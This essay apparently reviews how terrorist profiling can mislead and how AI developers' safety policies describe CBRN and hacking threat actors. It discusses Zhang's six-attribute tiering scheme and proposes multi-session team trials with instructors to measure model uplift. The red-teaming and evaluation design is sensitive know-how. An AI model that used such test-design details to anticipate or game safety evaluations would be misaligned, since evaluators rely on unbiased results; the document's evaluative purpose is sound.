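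Profiling can also create the evidence that seems to justify it. If two communities of equal size each produce ten plots, the police might discover six in the community they watch and two in the other. An analyst who trusts the police records will then conclude that the watched community is three times as dangerous and recommend watching it even more closely.

The harm to security is harder to measure but could be serious. People who expect the police to treat them as suspects have less reason to report a worrying friend or relative. Discrimination is one of the better predictors of terrorism, so a policy that singles out a minority could increase the number of actors it was meant to find. An organisation that understands the profile can also recruit people who don't fit it.

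AI companies could unintentionally make the same mistake. If the best-documented misuse comes from north-eastern Nigeria, an automated system trained on past cases might learn to treat questions in Hausa as dangerous. Most people who ask them are students, traders or farmers, and civilians in a war zone have good reasons to ask about explosives, drones and wounds.

Conduct is a fairer basis for suspicion, but it still produces many false alarms. Research cited by Kempkey and colleagues found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home. Having fought for a jihadist group is a far stronger signal than religion and justifies an investigation, but it doesn't justify assuming that a returning fighter is planning an attack.

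### How AI developers describe threat actors

AI developers also have to imagine who might misuse their models, because a safety test needs someone to play the attacker. Zhang examined the safety policies of the twelve leading developers that had published them by April 2026 and collected every description of a threat actor connected with CBRN weapons or hacking.

The descriptions have little in common. Amazon's policy refers to someone who is not an expert in the subject. The coding company Magic describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Google DeepMind mentions actors with low to medium resources but does not define either level. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no threat actors in either area. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly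 published nothing similar.

Some AI developers' policies cover groups. Anthropic's includes small teams with basic technical training and "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Meta's distinguishes small cells of limited skill from well-resourced groups of experts. These developers are therefore considering more than lone novices, even though the largest trials have mainly studied novices.

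Zhang proposes that every developer describe threat actors by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types requests into existing products | Makes advances that experts thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Complete mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
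| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The tiers allow 12,500 combinations, too many to test, but a developer would at least have to state which ones it had chosen. Zhang's examples include a graduate student in microbiology who works alone with little money, and a gang of five with money and good AI skills but little knowledge of its target. Both might count as "moderately capable", but a test designed for one could miss the danger from the other, because the student mainly needs help with planning and the gang needs information.

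### Whether motive and alliances are missing

All six attributes concern what an actor can do. They do not include motive, and no tier includes ties to other groups. Zhang intends the profiles to leave out identity and affiliation, which reduces the risk that a safety test will become a stereotype about a particular community.

A test of capability can reasonably leave out motive, because it measures how much a model would help someone who had already decided to cause harm. A forecast has to include motive, because the attempt rate depends on it. A test still has to specify the attacker's aim, because that affects what counts as success. JadePuffer's attack, for example, failed as extortion but would have succeeded as sabotage. Zhang's written examples already describe the student as ideologically committed and the gang as financially motivated. A seventh attribute could record the aim, such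 as money, disruption or mass killing, without mentioning religion or nationality.

The case for adding alliances is stronger. Zhang justifies including organisational capacity by citing research that links the number of people terrorist organisations kill to both their size and their connections, but the tiers measure only size and internal structure. Boko Haram's AI units, with five to 20 members, would fall in the lower or middle tiers. Their score would not show that Islamic State had supplied one faction with trainers, laptops and subscriptions.

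Zhang's scores reflect outside help only after a group has received it, once a trainer has raised its technical sophistication or a sponsor has raised its financial capacity. A group with outside connections can move up several tiers after one visit from a trainer, while an isolated group with the same scores may stay where it is for years. That difference matters to a developer deciding whether to release an open-weight model, who has to consider what groups will be able to do with it later.

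### Testing a connected team

Zhang suggests testing organised actors over several sessions, with participants dividing the work. A test meant to represent a group like Islamic State's West African branch would also need a trainer. Researchers could give some teams a few days with an instructor skilled in using AI models, let them send the instructor questions afterwards, and compare them with teams that had the same model but no instructor. If the instructor made little difference, alliances would probably matter less as models improved. If instructed teams did much better, a test on unaided novices would understate the danger from groups whose allies can train them.

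Such a test would also have to last longer than most. The forecasts Righetti used imply that, among science graduates, people willing to work for at least six months account for about 85 per cent of expected laboratory successes, but the largest laboratory trial lasted eight weeks. An organisation can pay people to continue after repeated failures and replace those who leave, so short trials probably underestimate what groups can do more than what individuals can do.

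Testing a useful number of teams requires many participants. The 153 participants in that trial would make only 30 teams of five. If six of 15 teams with AI succeeded and three of 15 without it did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 43 per cent of the time. Researchers would learn more by recording how far each team got and what stopped it than by counting complete successes.

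### Whether past adoption is a useful guide

All these forecasts rely partly on evidence from earlier technologies, and AI may be too different for the comparison to work. A chemical weapon or an armed drone has a few uses, while an AI model can help with planning, translation, programming, fundraising and repairs. Groups can also obtain a model almost instantly and get a better version a few months later. A record of who built chemical weapons in the 1990s would have been a poor guide to terrorists' use of mobile phones, and it might be just as poor a guide to AI misuse.

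The objection is convincing about who will use AI at all, because nearly everyone will, but it is weaker about who will use AI for a difficult and destructive project. That still requires someone who wants the result, persists through failures and obtains the materials, and the history of weapons programmes contains useful evidence about all three. AI also does not obviously weaken the restraint on groups that depend on a population's support.

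Attackers also do not necessarily use whatever is technically possible. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe a decade in which researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, small changes to an image that cause a computer to misidentify it. As of early 2025, they knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the more sophisticated methods to do harm, and people who wanted to fool a camera wore a mask instead. However, attackers also made little use of AI until late 2025, so low adoption can mean either that a tool is not worth using or only that it is not yet good enough.

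It makes sense to use different evidence for different parts of the formula. Past cases are most informative about aims and attempt rates, which depend on motives that change slowly. They are much less informative about the chance of success, for which even trials from 2025 are out of date. AI can also raise attempt rates, because people are more likely to try something they think they can do. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate for everyone except people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, who could already do much of the work.

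That assumption is partly testable. No year from 2018 to 2024 had more than ten recorded CBRN events worldwide. If AI is leading more people to try, the annual count should rise well above ten, and individuals should account for a growing share, even if almost all attempts still fail.
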